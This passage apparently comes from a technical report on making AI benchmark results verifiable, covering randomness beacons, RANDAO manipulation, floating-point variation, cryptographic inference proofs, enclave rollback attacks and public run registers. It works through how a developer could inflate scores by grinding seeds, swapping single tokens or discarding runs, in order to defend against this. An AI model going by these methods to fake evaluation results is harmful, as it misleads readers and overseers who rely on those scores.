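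2. The statement also names a beacon, a future round of that beacon, and a rule for the case that the round never appears.
3. The developer publishes a hash D of the statement in a place where somebody else records the date.
4. When the beacon publishes its value v for that round, anyone can compute a master seed Z = SHA-512(D ‖ v).
5. The seed for answer j to question i is a hash of Z, i and j. The developer runs the evaluation and proves every answer from its seed.

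Because D is part of the hash, two developers who name the same round get unrelated seeds. Kelsey and colleagues require the program that uses the beacon value to be entirely deterministic. If the grader is a language model that samples, its random numbers must also come from Z. Otherwise, the developer could grade the same answers repeatedly and keep the best result.

The value v proves only that the run did not start before the round. A developer could still write the statement after the round and backdate it because, as Lim and Yong point out, a timestamp on the beacon value does not establish when the prover's commitment became binding.

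### What a late change can do

Suppose the developer can still change its weights after the beacon round. If the seeds depend on the weight commitment, as they do here through D, every change produces new seeds, so the developer can only try one run after another. If the seeds don't depend on the commitment, the developer can adjust the model while the random numbers stay the same, which is a much better option for it than repeated tries.

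In the worked example with four tokens, u = 0.62 gave B. Raising A's logit by 0.49 would have given A instead, and if u had been 0.51, a rise of about 0.04 would have been enough. Suppose a model answers each of 200 questions correctly if u falls below 0.5 at one decisive token. For about ten of them, u will lie between 0.50 and 0.55. A developer who knows the seeds can fine-tune the model to give the right token a probability just over 0.55 on those ten questions, which adds five points to the score but only about 0.25 points to the model's true mean. Fine-tuning would probably change some other answers too, but the developer can check the result and try again before committing.

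The numbering of the questions matters just as much if the seed depends only on Z and the question's number. A developer who is allowed to number the questions after the round can choose which seed each question gets. With 200 questions, 200 seeds and a one-half chance that any given pairing produces a correct answer, some numbering almost certainly makes every answer correct. Finding it takes at most 40,000 answers, the same number as in 200 honest runs.

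Someone who chooses the grader once the answers exist can change the score without generating new ones. If a strict grader and a lenient one disagree on 4% of the answers, this choice can shift the score by four percentage points.

The developer must also choose the round before the beacon publishes its value. A beacon that publishes once a minute produces 1,440 values a day, and the best of 1,440 runs gains nearly 12 points in the example with σ = 3.5. For users who have not published a commitment in advance, Kelsey and colleagues recommend the value at noon UTC, if possible on the first of the month. That leaves a dishonest user 12 values a year to choose from, or more if readers accept excuses for using another time.

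### One operator

The NIST beacon publishes a value, called a pulse, every minute. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each pulse contains 512 fresh bits from at least two random number generators, one of which detects photons. The operator signs each pulse and includes the previous output in it, so the operator can't change an old pulse without breaking the chain. Users take the pulse's output, which is a hash of everything else in the pulse, including the signature.

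None of this stops the operator from knowing a pulse early. Kelsey and colleagues describe how compromised beacon software could produce its "random" bits by encrypting a counter. The bits would look random to everyone except an accomplice with the key, who could predict them all. Kelsey and colleagues also consider software that tries one pulse after another until it finds an output the attacker wants. If the beacon's signing hardware can make about a million signatures a minute, the software could choose 20 bits of the output, and about ten more if it worked a day ahead.

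However, the operator can help a developer raise an evaluation score without manipulating the pulse, by telling it one future pulse. The developer then grinds the salt of its weight commitment and, before the round, publishes the hash that gives the best result. The pulse is still random, and the public record shows nothing unusual. Lottery insiders have exploited this kind of advance knowledge. Verdict gives the example of the Hot Lotto fraud, committed by a lottery association's information security director.

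The NIST format offers two partial defenses. First, the operator can insert an unpredictable value from an outside source into the pulses at scheduled times, so nobody can compute later pulses before that value is known. If the operator does this once a day, a leak can reveal pulses at most a day ahead. Second, a user can combine two beacons. Each pulse contains a hash of a random string that the operator will release with the next pulse. The user takes the pulses of both beacons at one minute and both strings at the next, and hashes them together with D. The result is random if at least one operator is honest, as in Blum's coin toss.

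As in the coin toss, an operator that sees the other beacon's string first can still withhold its own. Under the procedure, users then abandon the attempt. If the developer's statement allows a second attempt, a dishonest operator can discard one unfavorable seed this way.

### A group that signs together

A group called the League of Entropy developed the Distributed Randomness Beacon, or drand, in 2019. The group's members jointly hold a signing key, and each round's value is a hash of their joint signature on that round.

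The signature is xH, computed from the message as in the elliptic-curve VRF, but no member knows the secret key x. In a small version where any two members can sign, member i holds the share xᵢ = x + ai, where a is another number that nobody knows. Each member publishes xᵢH. From the contributions of members 1 and 2, anyone can compute

2x₁H − x₂H = (2x + 2a − x − 2a)H = xH

Members 1 and 3 can compute the same point as (3x₁H − x₃H)/2. With a higher threshold t, the shares lie on a polynomial of degree t − 1 instead of a line, and any t contributions again determine xH. A member who dislikes the coming value can refuse to contribute, but the others will still produce the same value.

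Each key and round has only one valid signature, so even the whole group can't change a value once its key is fixed. But enough members acting together can compute all future values. With 20 members and a threshold of 11, any 11 could do this, and any 10 could stop the beacon by refusing to sign. Raising the threshold to 15 makes prediction harder but lets any 6 members stop the beacon. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifiable Random Sampling* that beacons in general offer no proof that a value is fresh if the whole committee is corrupt.

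An evaluation could use both types of beacon, for example by hashing D with the NIST pulse for noon and the drand value for two minutes later. A dishonest NIST operator would have to publish its pulse before learning the drand value. A dishonest drand group would know its own value in advance but could not change it or predict the NIST pulse. Nobody could predict or bias the seed unless both beacons were corrupt, although the drand group could still stop signing if it disliked the result.

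### Contributors who take turns

Ethereum is a blockchain whose participants, called validators, deposit currency as a stake and take turns proposing blocks. Its beacon, RANDAO, accumulates one contribution per block. Time is divided into 12-second slots, and 32 slots form an epoch. To propose a block, a validator signs the epoch's number, hashes the signature, and combines the hash with the current RANDAO value by XOR. Each validator has only one valid signature for a given epoch number, so it can't choose its contribution. But it can skip its slot, which leaves the RANDAO value unchanged.

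Anyone who controls the last slot of an epoch can choose between two final values by publishing or skipping their block. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) describes the case of the last two slots. Once the preceding slot has passed, someone who controls both can compute four outcomes: both blocks published, only the first, only the second, or neither. With the last k slots there are 2^k outcomes. They lose the reward for each block they skip.

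Ethereum uses RANDAO to decide who proposes later blocks, so researchers usually measure manipulation by how many extra blocks the manipulator gets to propose. Alpturer and Weinberg calculated that a participant with 5% of the stake can propose at most 5.048% of the blocks, and one with 20% at most 20.68%. These figures are long-run averages that assume the participant uses the best possible strategy and everyone else follows the rules.

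For a seed, the number of outcomes the developer can choose from matters more. A developer with 20% of the stake controls the last slot in one epoch out of five, and the last two slots in one out of 25. Controlling the last slot gives a choice of two seeds, which gains 2.0 points in the example with σ = 3.5. Controlling the last two gives a choice of four, which gains 3.6. Averaged over all epochs, the gain is only about half a point. A developer without any stake could also pay the last proposers to skip their slots.

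The gain is larger if the developer can pick a convenient epoch. The RANDAO value at the end of one epoch determines the proposers two epochs later, so everyone knows who will have the final slots almost 13 minutes before they come up. The developer's statement should therefore name an epoch whose proposers are not yet known. A large coalition could still prepare by starting several epochs earlier. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* gives stakers with 33% of the validators a 99.5% chance of securing a particular slot this way. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, explain that such attacks also fork out blocks that others have proposed, an effect that earlier models left out. They conclude that Ethereum should replace RANDAO.

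Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, extended the earlier calculation to rewards that vary between blocks. The incentive to skip a block grows if some of its reward carries over to the next one, or if several blocks in a row are worth more than the same number apart. They also found that penalties for missed slots near the end of an epoch can make honest behavior close to optimal again. But penalties large enough to outweigh the rewards on the blockchain may not deter a developer, for whom a better benchmark score could be worth far more.

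Other proposals limit the outcomes available to choose from. *Unpredictable RANDAO* would replace each proposer's contribution with a committee's threshold signature, which reduces the number of outcomes for k slots from 2^k to k + 1, or from 32 to 6 for five slots. In *RANDAO-based RNG*, Do, Tran and Le (2024) propose secret sharing instead and report that it prevents the attack under favorable network conditions.

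### Making the last contributor decide blindly

Withholding helps the last contributor only if it knows which seed each choice would produce. A verifiable delay function prevents this because it takes a long time to compute, even on many machines at once, though its result is quick to check. If the seed is this function's output on the final RANDAO value, a proposer must decide whether to skip its slot long before it can learn any of the possible seeds.

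The best-known construction repeats a squaring. One hashes the RANDAO value to a number g and squares it d times modulo a large number N, which gives

y = g^(2^d) mod N

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so additional processors don't help much. To check y without repeating the work, the verifier uses a method due to Benjamin Wesolowski. A hash of g and y determines a large random prime ℓ. The party that computed y divides 2^d by ℓ to get a quotient q and remainder s, then publishes π = g^q. The verifier can compute s quickly and checks that π^ℓ · g^s = y. An honest y passes because qℓ + s = 2^d. To pass with a false y, a cheater would have to find an ℓ-th root that nobody knows how to compute.

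The construction has a shortcut for anyone who knows the prime factors of N. Take N = 77, g = 2 and d = 10. The exponent 2^10 is 1,024, but someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can reduce it modulo 6 × 10 = 60 to get 4. Computing the answer, 2^4 = 16, then takes two squarings instead of ten. Factoring a 2,048-bit N is infeasible, but whoever generated it may have kept the factors. Users must therefore trust how N was made or use a different mathematical structure that has no such secret.

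The other drawback is time. A participant with 20% of the stake controls the last eight slots about once in 400,000 epochs, and eight slots last 96 seconds. If its hardware might be ten times as fast as everyone else's, the delay on ordinary hardware must exceed 16 minutes. A delay that long matters little in an evaluation that takes hours, but it is too long for a user waiting for a chatbot's reply. Somebody also has to do the computation for every seed.

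Long answers give an evaluation some of the protection that a delay function would. At 100 tokens per second, an answer of 4,096 tokens takes 41 seconds, which is longer than a proposer has to decide about its last slot. A test with one-word answers lacks this protection. A delay function doesn't help against an operator who knows the beacon's value a day early, because the operator's accomplice can also start the computation a day early.

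### An experiment with audit challenges

Lim and Yong's experiment shows the effect of taking the challenge from an outside source. In their attack on GPT-2, the prover changed its commitments until the audit missed two false chunks out of 25. They repeated the attack with audits of different sizes.

| Chunks selected | Chance that a random selection misses both false chunks | Average attempts until a miss | Most attempts in 200 trials |
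|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 77% | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 63% | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.00 | 16 |

If a single selection misses the false chunks with probability q, the prover needs 1/q attempts on average, and the measurements agree. The prover succeeded every time, however many chunks the audit selected. In a control test, Lim and Yong kept the commitments fixed and drew selections from 2,000 different challenge strings, which were test data rather than values from a real beacon. With ten chunks selected, the selection missed the false chunks 33.9% of the time, close to the expected 35%.

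Lim and Yong calculated how many attempts a prover would need for a model with 70 billion parameters, but did not carry out the attack. Their audit selects three of 161 chunks, so it misses a single false one with probability 158/161, or 98.1%, and the prover needs 1.019 attempts on average. This number is small mostly because the audit checks so few chunks. A beacon would prevent retries, but the prover's first attempt would still succeed 98.1% of the time. A verifier would need about 160 independent audits to catch the same false chunk with 95% probability.

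A beacon does more for token seeds than for audit challenges. An audit needs both an unpredictable challenge and enough checks to find the error, whereas an evaluation only needs random numbers that the developer did not select. In both cases, the prover must commit before the beacon round, and only one commitment may count.

### Beacon or nonce

A nonce is faster and simpler than a beacon, because an evaluator can send one as soon as it has the developer's digest, without involving anyone else. The NIST beacon adds a wait of up to a minute and RANDAO up to 6.4 minutes, plus the time any delay function takes. A beacon can also fail at the chosen time. The rule for that case needs care, because "use the next pulse" gives a second draw to an operator who knows the first value and can suppress it.

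A beacon lets people who took no part in the evaluation check the seed. Yeoh and colleagues needed the same kind of public check for a protocol that proves a quantum computer produced fresh random bits. In the original version, the client drew the challenge in private and timed the deadline with its own clock, so a third party reading the record could verify neither. They instead computed the challenge from the latest block of a blockchain and used the blockchain's timestamps to enforce the deadline. They acknowledge that the block's hash can be biased.

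A beacon also protects the developer, because a hostile evaluator can't search for a seed that makes the model look bad. A signed pulse can still be checked after the beacon shuts down, as long as someone has kept copies of the pulse and the public key.

An evaluation can use both an evaluator's nonce and a drand value if the steps happen in the right order. The developer publishes its digest, the evaluator then publishes a nonce, and the seed is a hash of the digest, the nonce and a later drand value. An evaluator who is secretly helping the developer can't choose the nonce to steer the seed, because neither of them knows the drand value yet. If the drand group is helping the developer instead, it can reveal its value in advance, but the developer still has to publish its digest before it learns the nonce.

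## How much choice does numerical error leave to the prover?

A seed that nobody chose prevents grinding only if it determines the text. With ordinary floating-point inference, the same weights, prompt and seed can give different text in different runs, so a proof that tolerates this variation also lets the prover choose among the results.

### How rounding changes the text

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum depends on the order of addition. With three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A language model adds thousands of terms at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order can change with the number of requests a server processes together, the type of GPU and the software.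 In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in a batch can also affect which experts process a token.

Most of these errors don't change the token. In the worked example with tokens A to D, A's interval of random numbers ends at 0.5. If rounding lowers A's logit by 0.01, the interval ends at 0.4975. A random number of 0.62 still gives B, but 0.499 now gives B instead of A. The model then continues from a different text, so later tokens can differ even without further rounding errors.

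Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs for one input. A prover could exploit this variation without changing the prescribed seed, by repeating a run with other batch sizes or on other GPUs and keeping the answer it prefers. Special software can remove most of the variation on fixed hardware. A verifier with the weights, the same software and the same type of GPU can then rerun the model and require an identical result.

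### Comparing a reply with a reference run

DiFR ("divergence from reference") is a statistical test for a verifier that has the weights and the seed but may have different hardware from the provider. The verifier runs its own copy of the model once over the provider's finished text. At each position, it starts from the same preceding text as the provider, so one early difference does not affect the rest of the comparison.

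The test is designed for the Gumbel-max trick. The verifier adds the noise from the shared seed to its own logits and scores the provider's token by how far it falls below the highest sum. The score is zero if both picked the same token and small if the provider's token came close to the highest sum. A cap limits the effect of very large scores. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

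Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 chat prompts, with replies of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs used different GPUs, different ways of dividing the model among them, and two inference programs. Other runs had a deliberate fault, such as 4-bit weights, attention data cached in 8 bits, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty run scores higher than an honest batch, so 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing.

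| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A provider that ignores the prescribed seed is therefore easy to catch within one ordinary answer. The small temperature change is difficult to detect here because the honest runs also differ from one another. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

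The test is much weaker against a prover that follows the seed and changes only a few tokens. In a simulated bug, the sampler ignored the logits at 1% of positions and picked one of the two most probable tokens at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal the bug. A variant that counts only the rarest, largest scores detected it, but used batches of 10,000 tokens. A prover could instead switch tokens only where the top two sums are nearly equal, which would keep its scores small, like those from honest rounding.

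DiFR also requires the verifier to know the provider's exact sampling code and the provider to let the client set the seed. If the provider picks the seed, it can grind seeds and still get a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check.

The ICML 2026 version of *DiFR* presents the test as a method for models with public weights. It adds that a verifier can check any logged request later if the seed was synchronized. Song objects that the client of a closed model doesn't have the weights, the seed or the hidden parts of the prompt. Song's FlashProve-Next and Solberg's Sable both replace the statistical test with a cryptographic proof that the verifier can check without the weights, but they treat rounding in opposite ways.

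### Removing the variation

Solberg replaces the floating-point model with a function that uses only integers. Its definition fixes the result of every rounding step, every table lookup and the final token draw, and integer sums don't depend on the order of addition. Solberg also proves that, in each part of the computation, the conditions that the proof checks allow exactly one output for given inputs. The prover therefore has no numerical choice once the weights, prompt, settings and seed are fixed.

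The integer model is less accurate than the original, the 16-bit Qwen2.5-32B. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the two models have the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. The integer model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. Solberg attributes about a third of the gap to storing attention's queries and keys in 8 bits.

The effect on test scores is smaller, at most 1.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 tests described earlier, while choosing the best of ten runs gained 5.4 points in the example with 200 questions and σ = 3.5. In the Qwen3 tests, dividing the scale better between queries and keys removed 23% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, without adding work for the prover. A developer can also measure the loss from integer arithmetic and publish it next to the score, but a reader cannot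 measure the effect of an unknown amount of selection.

However, the proved score belongs to the integer model. If the developer serves the 16-bit model to its users, they get different answers from those in the evaluation, even under the same seeds. A model can also be converted to integers in many ways, so the developer must fix the conversion, like every other setting, before it learns the seed. Solberg's conversion program is deterministic, so if the weights are public, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the result with the commitment.

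The integer function is also undefined for inputs that would take an intermediate value out of range. An honest prover must then stop without giving an answer. If the weights are public, the client can confirm this by running the function.

### Accepting what rounding allows

Song keeps floating-point serving and designs the proof to tolerate numerical error. The provider commits to a rounding contract, which limits the error of each type of operation. From this contract and the recorded inputs of the model's last step, the proof computes reference logits and the largest error R that any of them could have. It then accepts every token that the sampling rule could select with logit errors of up to R. Song proves that an honest provider's token always passes if the provider's software follows the contract.

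The size of the accepted range depends on a width δ, which is about 2R/T + 1/2,048 at temperature T. The factor 2 arises because the rule compares each logit with the highest one, and both can be wrong. If a token has probability π and its bucket in Song's sampling rule has probability β, a random draw of the noise makes the token acceptable with probability at most about

(1 + 2δ)π + δβ

Song estimates δ at 0.08 to 0.24 for 16-bit logits at temperature 1, and at about 0.0025 for 32-bit logits. The difference is large because the 16-bit format keeps only eight significant binary digits. For logits with values between 16 and 32, neighboring 16-bit values are 0.125 apart, so rounding alone can move a logit by 0.06. As the temperature falls, δ grows, reaching about 0.01 for 32-bit logits at temperature 0.2. These estimates come from measurements on small models, and Song has none for models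 with around 70 billion parameters.

The second term of the formula matters most for rare tokens. Suppose a token has probability 0.0001 and its bucket has probability 0.3. With δ = 0.0025, the formula allows the token about 0.085% of the time, about eight times as often as an honest sampler would produce it. With δ = 0.24, it allows the token 7% of the time, unless top-p excludes it. A single running total over the whole vocabulary would put every token in one bucket with β = 1, which is one reason Song rejects that method.

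The formula is approximate and can underestimate the probability. If the four tokens of the worked example form one bucket and δ is 0.0025, the formula gives B a probability of 0.304. Song's acceptance conditions themselves let B pass for any random number from 0.4975 to 0.8040, a range of 0.3065. When a rare token comes late in its bucket, the added term can be about four times as large as in the formula.

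Small changes to the acceptance rule can also greatly change how many tokens it accepts. In a test with 4,096 tokens, top-p of 0.95 and logit errors of up to 0.1, Song's rule accepted 2.6 tokens per position on average. A simpler rule, which let the prover supply the top-p cutoffs, accepted 676.

Song requires 32-bit logits and 32-bit partial sums to keep the range narrow. The default settings of PyTorch, the software that runs most language models, do not meet this requirement. With those settings, 2,268 of the 3,024 results that Song checked in two types of layer of a small Qwen3 model exceeded the permitted error, by a factor of up to 31. Changing the settings lowered serving speed by 1.2 to 2.7%.

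### How small choices add up

If a fraction d of the tokens in an answer have two acceptable choices, a 1,000-token answer has about 1,000d branch points. Song's widths and the DiFR experiments allow a rough estimate of d.

Suppose that each likely token has its own bucket and that top-p excludes the unlikely ones. The proof then accepts the runner-up whenever its noisy score is within 2δ of the winner's. If a token with probability π lost a small amount g of its score, it would still win with probability about π − gπ(1 − π), so it wins by less than g with probability about gπ(1 − π). Over all tokens, the probability that the winner leads by less than g is about g times the sum of π(1 − π). That sum is the probability that two independent seeds give different tokens. In the runs with the wrong seed, 76 to 85% of tokens still matched, depending on the model, because most tokens in a text are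 nearly certain. The sum is therefore 0.15 to 0.24 on average, and d is 2δ times that.

| Logits | Width δ | Share of tokens with a choice | Branch points in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.0025 | 0.08–0.12% | about 1 |
| 16-bit, low estimate | 0.08 | 2.4–3.8% | 24–38 |
| 16-bit, high estimate | 0.24 | 7–12% | 72–115 |

Even one branch point can help the prover. Suppose the model answers half of the questions correctly, and the prover tries every reply that departs from the original text at one branch point. If each alternative has an independent one-half chance of being correct, an average of one branch point per answer raises the score from 50% to about 70%. An average of 30 raises it to close to 100%.

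Most branch points probably matter less than this, because many only change the wording or come after the answer is fixed. If one in ten gives the model a real second attempt at the problem, the score rises to about 52% with 32-bit logits and 89% with 30 branch points per answer. The estimate also depends on the text. The match rates come from chat prompts at temperature 1, and a mathematical derivation may be more predictable. But a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers, which gives it ten times as many branch points.

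The calculation leaves out the rounding errors that the proof tolerates before the final step. The width δ covers only that step, from the model's last internal state to the logits. The proof checks each earlier step from the inputs that the provider recorded, so small errors in a useful direction could add up from layer to layer. Song does not claim that two runs that obey the contract will produce the same text. A developer might even train a model so that rounding differences determine its answers. Song cites work showing that such models are possible and treats them as outside the scope of verifiable inference.

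### How many tokens may break the rule

FlashProve-Next's proof checks only a random selection of tokens, and the accepted range applies only to those. By default, a separate threshold allows up to just under half of the tokens in a response to violate the sampling rule altogether.

The formal guarantee begins at the threshold, but the checks can also catch lower rates of false tokens. A proof fails if any of the 105 randomly checked tokens violates the rule. The provider can retry with a new salt, which changes the selection, but with a million attempts it could expect to pass only if no more than about 12% of the tokens were false. Song sets the threshold higher because the security analysis allows for far more attempts.

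For an evaluation, even 12% is far more than a cheating developer needs. The developer can let the model reason for 1,000 tokens and replace just one, such as the digit that gives the final answer. The 105 checks all miss that token with probability 0.999¹⁰⁵, or 90%, so the developer needs 1.11 attempts on average. It could do this for every question the model gets wrong and report a perfect score. Long answers make this easy, whereas a one-token answer is certain to be checked.

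Song does not require the system to prevent such tampering because, like nonce grinding, it saves no computation. A provider can save at most half of the computation by mixing in tokens from a model that needs less of it, but must keep both models in memory. The thresholds for the sampling rule and the rest of the computation can be lowered together, and Song gives the tradeoff.

| Threshold | Checks in total | Proving cost relative to the default | Chance of missing one false token in 1,000 |
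|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the number of sampling checks, which is a third of the total. Even with more than six times the default resources, the proof misses the false token half the time. Detecting it with 99% probability would take about 4,600 random sampling checks, so checking each of the 1,000 tokens once would be simpler.

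Preventing retries helps more. Song's mode with an external seed makes this possible, because an auditor can record the provider's commitment before revealing which parts the proof must examine. This mode has only 51 sampling checks, so a single false token passes 95% of the time. But a developer that changes one token in each of 200 answers would have only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of getting them all through, provided the auditor treats every failed proof as a violation. Changing 20 answers, enough to add ten points, would still succeed 36% of the time.

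Checking the sampling of every token would not be enough either. The proof derives the reference logits from a recorded internal state, and the developer could falsify that state at one position so that the token it wants becomes the correct one to sample. The proof also checks the computation behind these states only at random, so it would probably miss a single false one. To rule out even one forced token per answer, a proof has to cover the entire computation, as Solberg's does.

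## How can a verifier know that no run was dropped or repeated?

A proof that covers the whole computation, with a seed from a beacon, shows that one run is genuine but not how many other genuine runs there were. A developer could register an evaluation for noon on the first day of every month, run all twelve under unbiased seeds, and publish only the best. Every proof would pass, and in the example with 200 questions and σ = 3.5 points, the published score would be 5.8 points above the mean on average. The developer could also refuse to answer until a verifier's nonce gives a seed it likes, or look at a score and then claim that the run crashed.

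A developer that claims a run crashed does not need a new seed if inference uses exact integer arithmetic. The weights, prompt, settings and seed then determine every token, so restarting the run gives the same answers and the developer loses only time. With floating-point inference, the restarted run might give different answers. A system that draws its own seed at every start would produce a new evaluation.

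Private rehearsals are harmless for a similar reason. A developer may run the evaluation a thousand times before it registers, but the official seed does not exist yet, so a lucky rehearsal does not make a high official score more likely. After the seed appears, repeating the run gives the same score. Readers therefore need to know how many official seeds the developer received, because that is the number of scores it can choose from.

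### Refusing until the nonce suits

Solberg suggests two defenses against a server that samples at a positive temperature and refuses requests until it receives a favorable nonce. The client can count refusals for each prompt, or it can send nonces only under a commitment that requires the server to answer.

Counting refusals works well if each question has its own nonce. If a model answers correctly 30% of the time, a dishonest server must refuse an average of 2.3 times per question to get a nonce that gives a correct answer, or about 470 times over 200 questions. An honest server that fails on 1% of requests would refuse about twice. But if one nonce covers the whole evaluation, a few refusals are enough to raise the score, and they look ordinary. A developer that may refuse up to three times, and must decide each time before seeing the next score, gains an average of 2.8 points with the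 best strategy.

For the second defense, the server has to make its promise before it sees the nonce. The client could send the prompt and a hash of the nonce, and reveal the nonce only after the server signs both along with a deadline. If no answer comes, the client can show the signed promise to others. The server might still claim that the nonce never arrived, so the client should post it publicly. None of this helps when a developer evaluates its own model and is both client and server.

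Some refusals are honest, because Solberg's integer model is undefined when an intermediate value goes out of range. Solberg looked for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of real text and in 160 artificial sequences of 4,096 tokens, including random bytes and single repeated tokens, and found none. The search covered prompts but not generated text, and someone who knows the weights might be able to construct a prompt that pushes a value out of range. If the weights are secret, a client can't check a claim that this happened.

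### Privacy and the count of requests

A commercial service has reasons not to publish a request count. Song's FlashProve-Next has no request counter, because it would show each client how much the others use the service. It also replies "none" whether a client asks for the proof of an aborted request, an expired one or one that never existed. This protects other customers, but an auditor can't tell an abandoned run from one that never took place.

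Refusals can also leak information. If rounding makes some honest answers impossible to prove, the failures depend on the model's hidden internal values. Song calculates that even if only one response in 2²⁰ fails this way, an adversary who sends about 2²⁰ requests can learn something the proofs are supposed to hide.

Song proposes a public outage log to handle crashes and lost hardware. The provider must declare an outage for a stretch of time and for every customer in the same part of the service, rather than failing one request on its own. It also releases proofs at fixed deadlines, even when they are ready earlier. To drop one unlucky answer, it would have to announce an outage to all those customers. But a developer that runs its evaluation on a separate part of the service, where it is the only customer, can declare an outage there without affecting anyone else.

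### What an enclave can prove about itself

Trusted hardware seems to provide a trustworthy run with less computation than a proof requires. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip hashes the program it loads there and signs the hash, a procedure called attestation. An attested program could draw a seed, run a secret model on a benchmark and sign the score. Song objects that the verifier must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from timing or power use.

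Even if the hardware is perfect, attestation shows only which program ran. The developer can start that program 100 times, collect 100 validly signed scores and publish the highest.

The program could keep a record of earlier runs, but an enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it must store the record on a disk that the developer controls. Encryption prevents the developer from reading or editing the record, but not from replacing it with an older copy. In a rollback attack, the developer copies the disk before the first run and restores the copy afterwards, so the program finds no trace of that run. In a forking attack, the developer starts two copies of the program from the same saved state, and each copy behaves as if it were the only one.

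The usual defense is a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that can only go up. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that the program raises the counter whenever it saves its state and stores the new value with the data. After a restart, it compares the stored value with the counter, and an old copy's value will be lower. However, the program can't distinguish an attack from a crash between raising the counter and finishing the save.

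*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a system, PALÆMON, that uses such a counter at every start. PALÆMON starts only if its stored version matches the counter. If both are 7, it starts and raises the counter to 8 before it accepts any request. If someone kills it before it updates the stored version to 8, the two numbers no longer match and it will not start again. This also rules out forking, because at most one instance can run under a given key.

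*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes rollback detection, which ensures that a program never runs on old data but may leave it unable to continue, from rollback resistance, which also lets it recover. Being unable to restart after a power failure is a serious drawback for most software, but detection is enough for an evaluation if missing answers count against the developer. An attempt to repeat the run then produces no second score.

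The hardware limits of counters also matter less here, because an evaluation raises its counter only once per run. *CRISP* (2024) reports that the counters in Intel's SGX enclaves were too slow and too restricted to be practical, and that those in separate security chips are slow and wear out.

A more serious problem is that each counter belongs to one machine. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes how an attacker can exploit this when an enclave moves to a new machine but its counter doesn't:

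1. The enclave saves its state on the old machine with version number 1, and the attacker keeps a copy.
2. The enclave continues to run there and saves versions 2, 3, 4 and so on.
3. The attacker moves the enclave to a new machine and makes it save its state. The enclave finds no counter there, so it creates one and raises it to 1.
4. The attacker restarts the enclave with the old copy. Its version number is 1, which matches the new counter.

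A developer doesn't need this attack if the evaluation program accepts any machine with a fresh counter, because the developer can get 100 first runs by using 100 machines.

Someone else therefore has to keep the count. *Fidelius* (2018), a system that protects what users type into a compromised web browser, stores a revision number on a remote server. The server sends this number to the enclave at the end of attestation, and the enclave compares it with the number on the local data. A mismatch means that someone has restored old data or deleted new data. In an evaluation, the program could load the questions only after a public register had recorded the start of the run and issued a number for it. A run that began but never finished would then still leave an entry.

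An enclave can also make refusals much less useful. The program could encrypt its answers and release the key only after the register has received the encrypted file. The developer would not know the score when deciding whether to interrupt the run, although the running time or answer length might reveal something about it.

### Registering every run

A public register is a list that anyone can read and nobody can shorten without being noticed. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, as in the NIST beacon. Someone who saved the latest hash on Monday can check on Friday that Monday's entries are still there. The operator could show different lists to different people, so several organizations should publish the latest hash. They should publish it before each beacon round so that the operator can't help a developer by inserting an entry after the seed is known.

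An entry contains the developer's name, the test, the beacon round and the digest that fixes the model and settings. It stays in the list whether or not the developer later publishes a score. In the example at the start of this section, readers would see all twelve entries and any that had no score.

A rule of one run per model and test is hard to enforce, because a developer can make a "new" model by changing one weight or the salt in its commitment. The register should therefore limit runs by developer and test, for example to one run per release. Since each new version should get its own evaluation, the register should display all of a developer's scores on a test together. If twelve versions score between 44% and 56%, a reader will not mistake the last one's 56% for a breakthrough. Readers can also count the tries in the list to correct a p-value for selection.

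The developer might ask a contractor or subsidiary to register further runs. This doesn't help if readers accept only a result registered under the name of the company advertising it. The rule fails if the developer sets up several companies in advance and later sells the model through whichever one got a lucky result, so the register's operator has to know who controls each participant.

A register also needs a deadline for submitting proofs. Otherwise, a developer with a poor score could keep delaying for years by saying that its proofs were almost ready. After the deadline, an answer without a valid proof counts as missing, and the evaluation needs a rule for handling missing answers.

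### Scoring a missing answer

Suppose a developer registers a test of 200 questions and delivers valid proofs for only 194 answers. In one case, the developer wants to show that its model is good at mathematics, and 126 of the 194 answers are correct. In another, it wants to show that its model rarely helps with dangerous requests, and 10 of the 194 are harmful.

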